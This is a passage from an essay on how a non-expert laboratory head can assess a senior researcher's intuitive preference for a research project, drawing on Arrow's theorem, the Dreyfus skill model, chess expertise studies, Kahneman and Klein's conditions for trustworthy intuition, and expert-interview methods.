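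All this assumes that the scores measure more than rank order. Suppose the reviewers had given B an 8 for tractability instead of a 4. A would still rank first on tractability, and B on the other two criteria, but the first reviewer's total for B would rise to 8.3, and B would win. If a reviewer can say only that A is more tractable, and not by how much, weighted totals are meaningless. Okasha thinks people may be able to rank fruitfulness but not measure it.

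Rankings alone may not identify a best project when there are three or more options. Suppose a project C is added, and the rankings from best to worst are B, A, C on importance, A, C, B on tractability, and C, B, A on novelty. If the head compares two projects at a time and chooses the one that ranks higher on more criteria, the head will prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, so every project loses to another.

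Okasha connects this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting by treating each criterion as a voter. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while also meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that an option that wins on every criterion wins overall, that no single criterion always decides, and that the order of two options doesn't depend on how a third ranks. Reviewers can avoid this result by using numerical scores that are comparable across criteria, but then many rules are acceptable, and reviewers again face Kuhn's problem of choosing among them.

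### Whether anyone can argue for the weights

People can argue about weights by asking what each criterion is for. If the aim is to maximise expected value, importance represents the size of the payoff and tractability the chance of getting it, so their scores should be multiplied, not added. That gives A 54 and B 36. Multiplying by novelty as well gives A 162 and B 288, so the choice depends on whether novelty should count at all. If novelty only stands in for how few groups are working on a problem, the head can ask for a count of the groups. If it has value of its own, somebody should be able to say what that value is.

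The head can follow this argument without experience in the field. But scores are a poor substitute for probabilities. In the earlier calculation, A was six times as likely to succeed as B, but its tractability score is only a little over twice as high. Replacing the scores with proper estimates would make the rule easier to defend, though the estimates would again depend on the researcher's judgment.

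The philosopher John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, complains that Kuhn renamed the criteria "values" and discussed how scientists weigh them without asking whether they lead to the truth. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, holds that a rule of method is justified if following it reliably leads to true theories. He concedes that scientists still need judgment to decide which rules matter in a given case, and how much. A corresponding test for research directions would need a record of how reviewers scored past projects and what became of them. With enough cases, a statistician could estimate which weights would have picked the best projects. But the record would have no results for projects that nobody funded.

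Kuhn thought it useful that scientists have no single rule for choosing between theories. Before a field accepts a new theory, some scientists have to work on it while others stay with the old one, and if everyone applied the same rule to the same facts, everyone would make the same choice. Fleisher recounts other philosophers' reply that scientists can divide up this way even if they share the same values. Rewards for being first can lead some of them to work on less likely ideas, where they have fewer competitors. On either account, a field may benefit when researchers make different choices, but the head can't tell from this what to do with money for one project.

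### Reasons without a rule

In a weighted sum, each quality counts the same way in every case. Some philosophers think good judgment does not work like this, and that people can have reasons for a verdict without any rule that leads from the reasons to the verdict.

Sibley (1959) argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* that an object's ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic description but can never guarantee that one applies. A vase is delicate because of features that anyone with normal eyesight can see, such as its thin walls and pale colours, but another vase with thin walls and pale colours might be insipid. A painting done entirely in pale pastels, however, cannot be garish. Research taste seems to work in a similar way. Hamming's test rules out antigravity because nobody has any way to attack it, but no list of features guarantees that a problem is promising.

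*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* starts from Sibley's view and concludes that people have no rational basis even for ranking one artwork above another. The comparison between art and research is limited, however, because research directions eventually produce results or fail to. It is therefore at least possible to check whether a judge who has no rule chooses research directions well.

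In *Critical Communication* (1949), Arnold Isenberg asked what purpose critics' reasons serve if no general rule supports them. His example was a critic's remark that the outline of the figures in El Greco's *The Burial of the Count of Orgaz* rises and falls like a wave. No one believes that wavy outlines make paintings good, so the remark cannot prove that this painting is good. But it directs viewers' attention to the outline, and once they see what the critic saw, they can judge the painting for themselves.

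The senior researcher could likewise tell the head to look at the gaps between the errors in project B's data. The head would probably see that the gaps repeat, but she might not see why that is promising. Isenberg's critic speaks to people who can already respond to paintings, and the head may lack the equivalent ability with research data.

John McDowell made a similar claim about ethics in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). However carefully someone writes down the rules of good conduct, following them mechanically will sometimes be wrong. This might be because, as Jonathan Dancy argues, whether a fact is a reason, and what it is a reason for, can depend on what else is true. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red. Likewise, regular errors are a reason to pursue an anomaly, unless they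 occur at the frequency of the mains electricity, which suggests interference. The researcher could keep adding exceptions to the rule, but on McDowell's and Dancy's view the list would never be complete. Even so, an incomplete list isn't necessarily useless, and a rule with ten exceptions might serve the head well enough.

Critics of this view object that a reason must generalise to count as a reason. If regular errors support project B but would support no other project, mentioning them adds nothing to saying "I prefer B". They add that the researcher must have learned from earlier anomalies, which would be impossible if those had nothing in common with this one.

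Dancy can reply that a reason carries over to any case that is alike in every relevant respect. He denies only that anyone could list all those respects in advance. A researcher can therefore learn from past cases even if no short description covers them all.

If this reply is right, the head can test a reason by asking about similar cases. Someone arguing against B might bring up an older anomaly whose errors were just as regular but turned out to come from a loose cable. The researcher might answer that those errors changed with room temperature and these do not, which the head can check. But if the researcher can only answer that this case looks different, the head has learned nothing, because someone with no taste could say the same.

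## The Dreyfus claim that experts stop following rules

An expert who can say only that a case looks different may be describing honestly how experts judge. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, both at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that experts stop following the rules they relied on as beginners. If they were right, the laboratory head would gain little by asking the senior researcher for the rule that favours project B, because the researcher wouldn't have one.

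### From rules to cases

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report funded by the US Air Force, lists the stages as novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) includes the advanced beginner after the novice and omits mastery, which the 1980 report describes as moments of complete absorption. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the later version with someone learning to drive.

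| Stage | What changes | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features anyone can recognise | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reads 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Learns from examples to recognise features that nobody has defined precisely | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Copes with too many features by choosing a plan, which settles what to ignore | Attends to speed on an exit ramp, works out whether it is too high, then decides what to do |
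| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, but still has to decide what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees at once both what matters and what to do | Eases off the accelerator without deciding to |

In this account, learners use experience to divide situations into finer and finer classes, each with its own response. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position. No instructor could prepare a list that long, so learners have to learn the distinctions from cases.

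The brothers based the stages on learners' descriptions of how practice changed the way a task looked to them. Their sources included an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals. They distrusted laboratory experiments, which they thought removed the familiar context that experts rely on. The theory is therefore a good record of what becoming an expert feels like, but such reports are weak evidence about processes people are not aware of.

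### Why asking for rules might fail

The argument that matters for research taste runs as follows:

1. An expert recognises a whole situation as similar to earlier ones, and the response comes with the recognition.
2. This kind of recognition uses no rules, not even unconscious ones.
3. So anyone who asks an expert for rules will get the ones the expert learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, aimed this argument at expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, who built such programs, believed that experts' rules had become automatic, like the steps of tying a shoe, and that an interviewer could recover them. But when he suggested a rule, experts tended to accept it and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it wasn't true. The Dreyfuses concluded that the experts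 were distinguishing thousands of special cases and not following rules at all.

The Dreyfuses had a similar worry about expert testimony in court. A ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets may have no doubt that a bullet came from a particular gun, but a jury will disregard testimony that rests on experience alone. The expert must instead describe individual marks and connect them by rules, though the Dreyfuses thought the expertise lay elsewhere. They feared that courts would ignore honest experts in favour of people who were good at sounding convincing. A laboratory head who judged researchers by their arguments would run the same risk. However, a mistaken examiner can sound as certain as a correct one, and describing the marks at least lets a second examiner check them.

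### Chess at five seconds a move

The brothers' best-known demonstration concerns the claim that experts recognise what to do without working it out. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. According to Dreyfus, Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games.

Dreyfus gives no scores, and no results for Kaplan against the same opponent when he wasn't adding numbers. Kaplan was the stronger player, so he could have played worse than usual while adding and still come out ahead. Adding numbers also may not stop someone from picturing a move or two ahead. Even if it does, the demonstration only tests whether Kaplan needed conscious calculation, and some unconscious process could still have applied rules.

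There is better evidence that chess experts recognise a lot very quickly. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 strong players a series of positions for five seconds each and asked who was ahead, on a seven-step scale. A chess program supplied the correct answers. The average error was 1.58 steps for the weakest group and 1.17 for the world-class players, and differences in players' chess ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in error. Chess manuals list things to compare, such as king safety and control of the centre, but rarely include a method for combining them. Chassy and colleagues note that strong players seldom go through such a list.

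These quick judgments were far from perfect. The positions were spread evenly over the seven steps, so someone who knew no chess and always answered "equal" would have been off by $12/7 \approx 1.71$ steps on average. The weakest group, all serious tournament players, did only slightly better.

Experts also improve on their first ideas when they have time to think. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in each position while thinking aloud. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report the results. The moves players finally chose were better than the first ones they mentioned, for stronger and weaker players alike, and the gain was larger in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first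 move 73% of the time in easy positions but 22% in difficult ones. Chassy and colleagues object that players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they name any move, so the first move is a poor measure of intuition. This objection doesn't undermine the finding that further thought helped.

Vidulich and Tsang compared the moves of 20 grandmasters in standard games, at about three minutes a move, with their moves in blitz games, at about 7.5 seconds a move. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one available, in units of roughly one pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

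People have read similar results in opposite ways. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that the world champion Garry Kasparov played only slightly worse against several strong opponents at once, when he had little time for each move. His performance fell from 2750 to 2646 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. Critics replied that such a drop would have moved him from first place in the world to about sixtieth. By the Elo formula, the weaker Kasparov could expect to score

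$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{104/400}} \approx 0.35$$

points per game against the stronger one, where an even match would give 0.5. So the lack of time cost him a good deal, but he still played like a grandmaster.

Playing fast does not show that a player has stopped thinking. Montero (2019) argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* that players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game.

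Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, answer that the theory always allowed for deliberation. They say that experts decide without solving problems only "when things are proceeding normally", and that a chess master who looks ahead still judges the resulting positions by intuition. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's recordings of players thinking aloud, which show them searching ahead even in an ordinary position that several of them found familiar. Gobet has the stronger case on chess, though every search must stop at some position, which the player then has to judge.

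Dreyfus and Rousse also repeat a warning from 1982 that matters more for research. Looking ahead works in chess because a future position is as complete and easy to read as the present one. A researcher cannot inspect project B as it will stand in two years. The chess results therefore show that experts can gain from deliberation, but they do not measure how much a researcher would gain from it when choosing a direction.

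### Rules inside recognition

The psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase accepted that experts recognise good moves but explained the recognition differently. In their theory, a chess player remembers many chunks, small groups of pieces that often occur together. Recognising a chunk brings to mind moves or plans that tend to work with it. The player may be unaware of this, but a programmer could write each chunk as a rule, such as "if these pieces stand like this, consider that move".

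Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and intuition*, extended the theory to explain why experts seem to grasp a position as a whole. They proposed that when a player meets a chunk often, it grows into a template, a larger pattern with room for details that vary. The five-second experiment tested this idea, since players who build up their view of a position from parts should do worse when there are more pieces. The average error rose from 1.31 steps for positions with about 16 pieces to 1.50 for positions with about 25. Chassy and colleagues count this against the Dreyfuses, but it is only modest evidence, since crowded positions might be harder to judge whether or not players build them up from parts.

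In their 1980 report, the Dreyfuses conceded that no argument shows in principle that the brain could not store its examples as abstract rules. They said only that no experiment supports the idea. Their case therefore relied heavily on the failures of expert systems. In *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) predicted that no program using rules taken from experts would ever surpass those experts. They cited a test of the medical program Internist-I on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program missed 18, a team of hospital clinicians missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed eight.

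They mentioned another medical program, MYCIN, without discussing a test in which it had done much better. MYCIN chose antibiotics by applying rules about infectious diseases, and it could explain its reasoning. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) asked eight specialists to assess prescriptions from MYCIN and nine human prescribers for ten cases of meningitis, without telling them which were MYCIN's. The prescribers had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the cause of the infection (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*).

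The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. *Case Study*, a University of St Andrews teaching slide, lists scores of 40 to 60 for five members of Stanford's medical faculty, 60 for a postdoctoral fellow, 45 for a resident and 30 for a student. The slide labels the scores as points out of 80, but MYCIN's 65 was a percentage, so the others presumably are too.

Eight specialists rated prescriptions for ten cases, so MYCIN's lead of five percentage points over the best human prescriber amounts to about four ratings out of 80, which is too few to show that it was better. But it at least matched specialists, which the Dreyfuses thought a rule-based program could not do. The ratings measured whether other experts approved, not whether patients would have recovered, and the experts rejected about four in ten prescriptions even from the best human prescribers. Choosing among known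 drugs is also a much narrower task than choosing a research direction. MYCIN's results are enough to refute a claim about all expertise, but they don't show that anyone could write down a researcher's taste.

### Three claims that people run together

"Experts don't follow rules" can mean any of the following:

- Experts do not consult rules when they judge.
- No set of rules describes the judgments they make.
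- Experts can give no useful reasons for their judgments.

The evidence from fast chess supports only the claim that experts do some of what they do without consulting rules. Rules may still describe what they do. Cyclists obey an equation for balance that most of them have never seen. The 1980 report contains another example, from research on judges who set bail and pass sentence. The judges followed published guidelines in a laboratory, but in court they relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended instead. Their decisions in court could have been predicted fairly well with the rule "look up the recommendation".

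Experts can also give useful reasons when no rule describes their judgments, as Dancy's view of reasons allows. Dreyfus says that players learn to recognise a weakened king's side from examples, because nobody has defined it precisely. A player can still give "the king's side is weak" as a reason for attacking and back it up by playing out the attack on the board, even after choosing the move in two seconds. The attack may not have prompted the choice, but it is a good reason for the move if the opponent has no defence.

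This also weakens the claim that questions return experts to a beginner's level. The 1980 report describes pilots who flew worse when they suddenly reflected on what they were doing, but a pilot who explains a decision after landing cannot harm the flight. Feigenbaum's experts did not answer like beginners either, because a beginner knows the rule but not the patients it doesn't fit. An interviewer should ask about those patients next.

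### What the senior researcher could still say

If the head asks for the rule behind the preference for B, the researcher may offer something like "always follow up an anomaly that survives a rerun". The researcher has probably ignored plenty of such anomalies, so the rule is a bad guide to the researcher's taste, as the Dreyfuses would expect. A debater for A could easily discredit the rule by listing those cases. The head would then be wrong to conclude that the preference for B has no basis, because the debater has refuted only a rule that the researcher never used.

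Someone who studied the researcher's past choices might find a better rule, or train a model that predicts those choices without a rule. Even if the rule fails, the researcher can still point to features of B's errors that the head can check.

The Dreyfuses' theory also gives the head a reason to expect an explanation. They held that experts respond without reasoning when a situation resembles many earlier ones, but have to reason through an unfamiliar situation much as a beginner does. If the anomaly behind B resembles others the researcher has seen, the researcher may be able to name some of them, and the head can ask what became of them. The head's trust in the resemblance would depend on how many there were and whether the researcher ever learned how they turned out. If the anomaly resembles nothing the researcher has seen, the theory offers no grounds for trusting an unexplained preference,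 and the head can fairly ask for the reasoning.

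## When an intuition can be trusted without its reasons

The head of the laboratory may have to decide on project B even if the senior researcher never manages to explain why they prefer it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out a way to assess such judgments without knowing the reasons behind them, which is to ask how the expert acquired the intuition. The two came from research traditions with opposite attitudes to experts.

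### Fire commanders and army interviews

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents. The researchers examined 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing. At 127 of them, the officer recognised the situation as typical and took the usual action for it. Officers compared options in fewer than 12% of cases.

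In Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making, a commander recognises a kind of situation, and one plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and goes ahead if no problem appears. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the action or turns to the next most plausible one.

One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water did less than he expected, and the house grew very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally follow a familiar pattern.

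Recognition was less useful at an oil pumping station fire that took a week to contain. The officers had never faced anything like it. They compared options or had to devise new ones in more than half of the 22 decisions there, versus about one in eight at the other incidents.

Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide, relying on the officers' memories. Their study describes expert intuition but doesn't measure how good it is.

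Kahneman belonged to the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which studies mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. The tradition grew partly out of a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information but were more accurate in almost every case. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

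Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein spent several years comparing their views. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009) they report that they mostly agreed. They concluded that fire commanders and clinicians differ less in ability than in what their work lets them learn.

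### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein adopted Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, prompted by cues in the situation. It follows that an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment is valid, which means that cues someone could objectively identify have stable relationships with later events or with the outcomes of possible actions.
2. The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

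Both conditions are necessary. When both hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

An environment can be valid and still uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their choices reliably improve their chances. Long-term political forecasting, by contrast, has almost no validity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

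Feedback can also mislead, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked environments. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A laboratory head who assigns the best staff to her favourite projects could similarly help those projects succeed, which would seem to confirm her taste.

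Kahneman and Klein hold that the valid cues required by the first condition must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert cannot name them. If they are right, a skilled preference for B rests on features that somebody could describe, though the head might still not know how much weight to give them.

### Confidence, agreement and narrow expertise

The researcher's confidence in B is poor evidence that the conditions hold. Correct and incorrect intuitions feel alike, and people are often unaware of where theirs came from. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. For example, a researcher might treat the errors being evenly spaced and their recurring at a fixed interval as two pieces of evidence, when they are the same fact.

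Agreement among experts can mislead as well. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a web page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when highly confident. A majority vote got 24 out of 50 right. Yet the experts agreed so much that their 15 opinions were worth fewer than two independent ones. If senior researchers have all picked up the same beliefs about anomalies, the head will learn little by consulting more of them.

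A professional may also have real skill at some tasks in a job and none at closely related ones, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging a company's prospects but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced. People find it hard to see where their own skill ends, and success at one task can make them overconfident at another.

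A researcher could be good at telling a real effect from an equipment fault but bad at judging whether the effect deserves two years of work. The psychologist James Shanteau included physicists and mathematicians in a 1992 list of professions with genuine expertise, but skill at solving problems may not extend to choosing which ones to work on.

### Experiments, projects and directions

How much feedback researchers receive depends on what they are choosing. In five years, a researcher might choose 500 experiments (two a week for 50 weeks a year), ten projects, and one new research direction.

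| Choice | Time to a result | Results in 20 years | Time to collect 67 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Days | 2,000 | 8 months |
| Project | Months | 40 | 34 years |
| Direction | Years | 4 | 335 years |

The figure of 67 comes from asking how many results it takes to tell taste from luck. Say that random choices succeed 50% of the time and a researcher with taste succeeds 65% of the time. A one-sided test with a 5% risk of mistaking luck for taste, and an 80% chance of detecting taste that is really there, requires about

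$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.65 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 67$$

results. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 40 results, the chance of detecting the researcher's taste is only a little better than even. Stronger taste shows sooner, and a researcher who succeeds 75% of the time needs only about 23 results.

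An observer needs this number to detect a skill, but a person can acquire the skill from fewer examples. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them, and a researcher learns more from a project than whether it succeeded. Still, a researcher who cannot tell skill from luck will struggle to know which hunches to keep.

The 40 results also don't cover the projects the researcher declined. If 65% of those would have succeeded too, a 65% success rate on the chosen projects is no evidence of taste.

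Both conditions can plausibly hold for experiments. A researcher who has used the same equipment for years has made hundreds of predictions and seen a clear result within days of each. If that researcher says a planned measurement will be too noisy to use, the head has good reason to believe it without an explanation.

For projects, the evidence is mixed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in natural language processing which of two ideas from published papers had performed better. Five researchers voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time. Picking the most accurate researcher on each topic, once the results were known, raised this only to 60.0%. Unlike the web-page experts, these researchers don't seem to have shared a mistaken theory. Individuals agreed with their group's majority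 75.1% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had voted by tossing coins.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it access to older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Valid cues seem to exist, but the researchers had not learned to use them. A lack of feedback may be the reason, since no researcher sees 6,000 outcomes. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, though, because they spent about nine minutes on each pair and were judging summaries of other people's ideas.

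Other studies have found researchers too hopeful. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found this in scientists' forecasts for trials they were leading. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* asked experts to forecast the results of five replication attempts. All five attempts failed, and only 39% of the forecasts pointed in the right direction. With no successes to compare, the study could not show whether experts can tell a sound finding from a weak one.

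An optimist might still rank projects correctly, but the choice between A and B depends on whether B's chance of success is nearer 15% or 10%. The head should therefore give some weight to a person's unexplained preference for a project only if that person has a good record with similar projects.

Researchers lack the opportunity to learn how to choose directions. Even a researcher whose four directions all succeeded would not pass the 5% test, since four coin tosses all land heads one time in 16. It is less clear whether the environment is valid. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people evidence about 100 advances in AI and asked yes-or-no questions about whether each was feasible. The participants answered 73.0% correctly, so the future of a field is at least partly predictable. But many of the events had already happened,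 and although participants skipped those they recognised, knowing how the field had developed since could still have helped them. Forecasting whether someone will achieve an advance also differs from choosing what to work on. The head should not choose a direction on intuition alone.

### Other ways to get feedback

A researcher rarely has to wait five years to learn anything about a direction, because early experiments work or fail and colleagues gain or lose interest. These early signs help only as far as they predict the final outcome. Suppose an early sign matches the final outcome 75% of the time, for successes and failures alike. A researcher whose directions succeed 65% of the time will see good early signs in $0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25 = 57.5\%$ of cases. Telling 57.5% from 50% takes about 273 signs, roughly four times the 67 outcomes needed to tell 65% from 50%. The signs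 also have to come from separate choices, since ten encouraging months on one project are not ten independent tests.

Nobody can know how accurate early signs are unless some projects with bad ones continue to the end. If a laboratory drops all such projects, its researchers will learn to pick projects that start well, which may not be the ones that succeed.

Researchers also learn from projects they do not run. *Research Taste Exercises* recommends that researchers notice when other people try an idea they have already had, and compare the result with what they expected. They can even learn the outcomes of projects they declined this way. Someone who records predictions for ten of other people's projects and two of their own each year will have 67 results in under six years.

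Reading published papers is a weaker substitute. Failed projects often go unpublished, and a reader who knows the result can easily believe they would have predicted it. A paper may also leave out the cues that an intuition about B would depend on, such as an odd pattern the researchers noticed in the raw data at the start.

A long record may include evidence that no longer applies because the field has changed. Researchers who needed 34 years to collect 67 project outcomes would have learned some of their lessons from methods nobody uses any more. When Wen and colleagues trained an older model on the same 6,000 pairs, it was only 53.7% accurate. They suspect that it lacked recent knowledge of the field, though it was also weaker in general. Some regularities last longer than others. A loose cable probably produces much the same errors now as it did 20 years ago, but views about which effects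 matter may change within a few years. The head can ask for only recent cases, but then she will have fewer.

### Arguing about the expert instead of the direction

Kahneman and Klein say that the safe way to evaluate a judgment is to consider the environment and the judge's history of learning it. A head who cannot weigh the reasons for B can still do this. In a debate, the system arguing for B could try to establish that:

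1. The researcher's judgment is of a specific kind, such as telling a real effect from an equipment fault.
2. People or models have done better than chance at judgments of this kind, so valid cues exist.
3. The researcher has made many such judgments and soon found out whether each was right.
4. The anomaly behind B resembles those earlier cases.

The opponent can attack any of these claims, for instance by finding failures that the researcher left out. The head can follow most of the dispute without experience in the field, because much of it concerns dates, counts and records.

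Suppose the researcher wrote down a verdict on 20 earlier anomalies before anyone reran the experiments, and 15 verdicts proved correct. Coin tosses would do that well only about 2% of the time. But the head should also check how many of the anomalies were equipment faults. If 16 were, someone who blamed the equipment every time would have been right 16 times, once more than the researcher.

Even if the researcher's record holds up on this question, it supports only part of the case for B. It makes it more likely that the errors come from a real effect, but not that the effect is worth explaining, because the researcher has had far fewer chances to learn to judge that. The head could reasonably pay for a rerun on the researcher's word but decline to fund a two-year project.

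Any claim that a profession meets the conditions needs evidence, because such claims are easy to make. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes intelligence analysis as a field where important tasks arguably meet them, but Shanteau's earlier review listed it among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly. Both could be right about different tasks, so the debater has to show results for the task in question.

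The fourth claim can raise the original problem again, because if only an expert can see whether B's anomaly resembles the earlier ones, the head must trust the researcher on that too. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an unfamiliar case as part of genuine expertise, but warn that professionals often misjudge where their skill ends.

Sometimes no such argument is available. The researcher may never have recorded any predictions, and people may remember their successes better than their failures. A new field has no past cases. Two researchers with equally good records may disagree about B, and then the head cannot use their records to decide. When a direction is unlike anything the researcher has tried, the head needs either reasons she can weigh or a small first experiment that will give a clear result soon.

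## Interview methods that draw out what experts notice

The head of the laboratory may still get reasons she can weigh, even if the senior researcher has no answer to "Why do you prefer B?" Psychologists have developed better ways to question experts, known as cognitive task analysis. These interview and observation methods aim to identify the decisions behind skilled performance and the cues that prompt them. A good interview can bring out reasons the expert has never had occasion to mention, though not reasons that nobody could state.

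### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the critical decision method in 1988, during their research on fire officers. Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes it as an interview about a real, non-routine event that required expert decisions. The interviewer asks what happened on one occasion, whereas Feigenbaum had asked for general rules.

The method extends the critical incident technique, an older way of interviewing people about important events. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, list memory tasks and the analysis of what people say while thinking as parts of it. The interviewer goes over the same incident several times, in what Gary Klein calls "multiple sweeps", and looks for something different each time:

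1. The expert picks an incident in which experience made a difference. A routine case is less useful, because a beginner would have done the same thing.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends including physical events, such as an alarm going off, as well as what the person saw and thought at the time.
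3. The interviewer returns to each decision and asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, and what the situation reminded them of. *Interview guide*, a list of such questions, also covers what the person expected to happen next and when that expectation changed.
4. The interviewer asks what a novice would have missed, and what would have led the expert to decide differently.

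The timeline can rule out some explanations. If an officer says he gave the order to leave a building because of an alarm, but the alarm went off after the order, he must have been responding to something else. The later questions help to identify what it was. The officer who credited a sixth sense, for example, could still describe what he had noticed in the house.

Interviewers often combine the critical decision method with observation. Baxter, in *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, wanted to know what would make staff in a neonatal intensive care unit accept a program that advised on ventilator settings. Baxter studied how the unit organised its work before using the method. Observation can reveal things that staff don't mention in an interview because they take them for granted.

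*A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes using the method with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems. Debugging is close to the first step of project B, finding out why a system produces something it shouldn't. But programmers usually learn whether a diagnosis was right as soon as they try the fix.

### Questions for the senior researcher

Nobody knows yet how project B will turn out, so an interviewer would have to ask about an earlier event, such as the day the researcher stopped treating the errors as noise. The answers below are invented to illustrate what each question is meant to draw out.

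| Question | Possible answer | What the head can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do that day, in order? | Plotted each run separately, saw the pattern, recalibrated the equipment and plotted the runs again | Compare the account with the laboratory's log |
| What were you looking at when you changed your mind? | The gaps between the errors, which were equal in every run | Look at the plots |
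| What were you hoping to find out by recalibrating? | Whether the errors would disappear, as they should if the equipment had drifted | See whether they did |
| What did the errors remind you of? | A loose cable years ago, though those gaps changed as the room warmed up | Ask for the old data and compare |
| What would a new student have missed? | The whole pattern, because a student would have averaged the runs | Average the runs and see whether the pattern goes |
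| What would have made you drop it? | Gaps that changed when the sampling rate changed | Pay for that test |

The last answer is probably the most useful to the head because it names a result that would count against the researcher's preference, which nobody else could examine before. The test might take a day, and the head can understand its result without experience in the field. The answers may not describe what really led the researcher to prefer B, but the test is worth running either way.

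A careful interviewer would also ask about an anomaly that the researcher noticed and decided to ignore. If that anomaly also had equal gaps, the gaps cannot be the whole reason for preferring B, and the interviewer can ask what the difference was.

Most of these answers concern whether the errors come from a real effect. To find out whether the effect is worth two years of work, an interviewer could ask what the researcher would do with it, or which results in the field would have to change. Even if the answers were clear, the head would need to know the field to judge whether those changes matter. The interview therefore helps her judge B's chance of success more than how much that success would matter.

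### Nurses who recognised infections early

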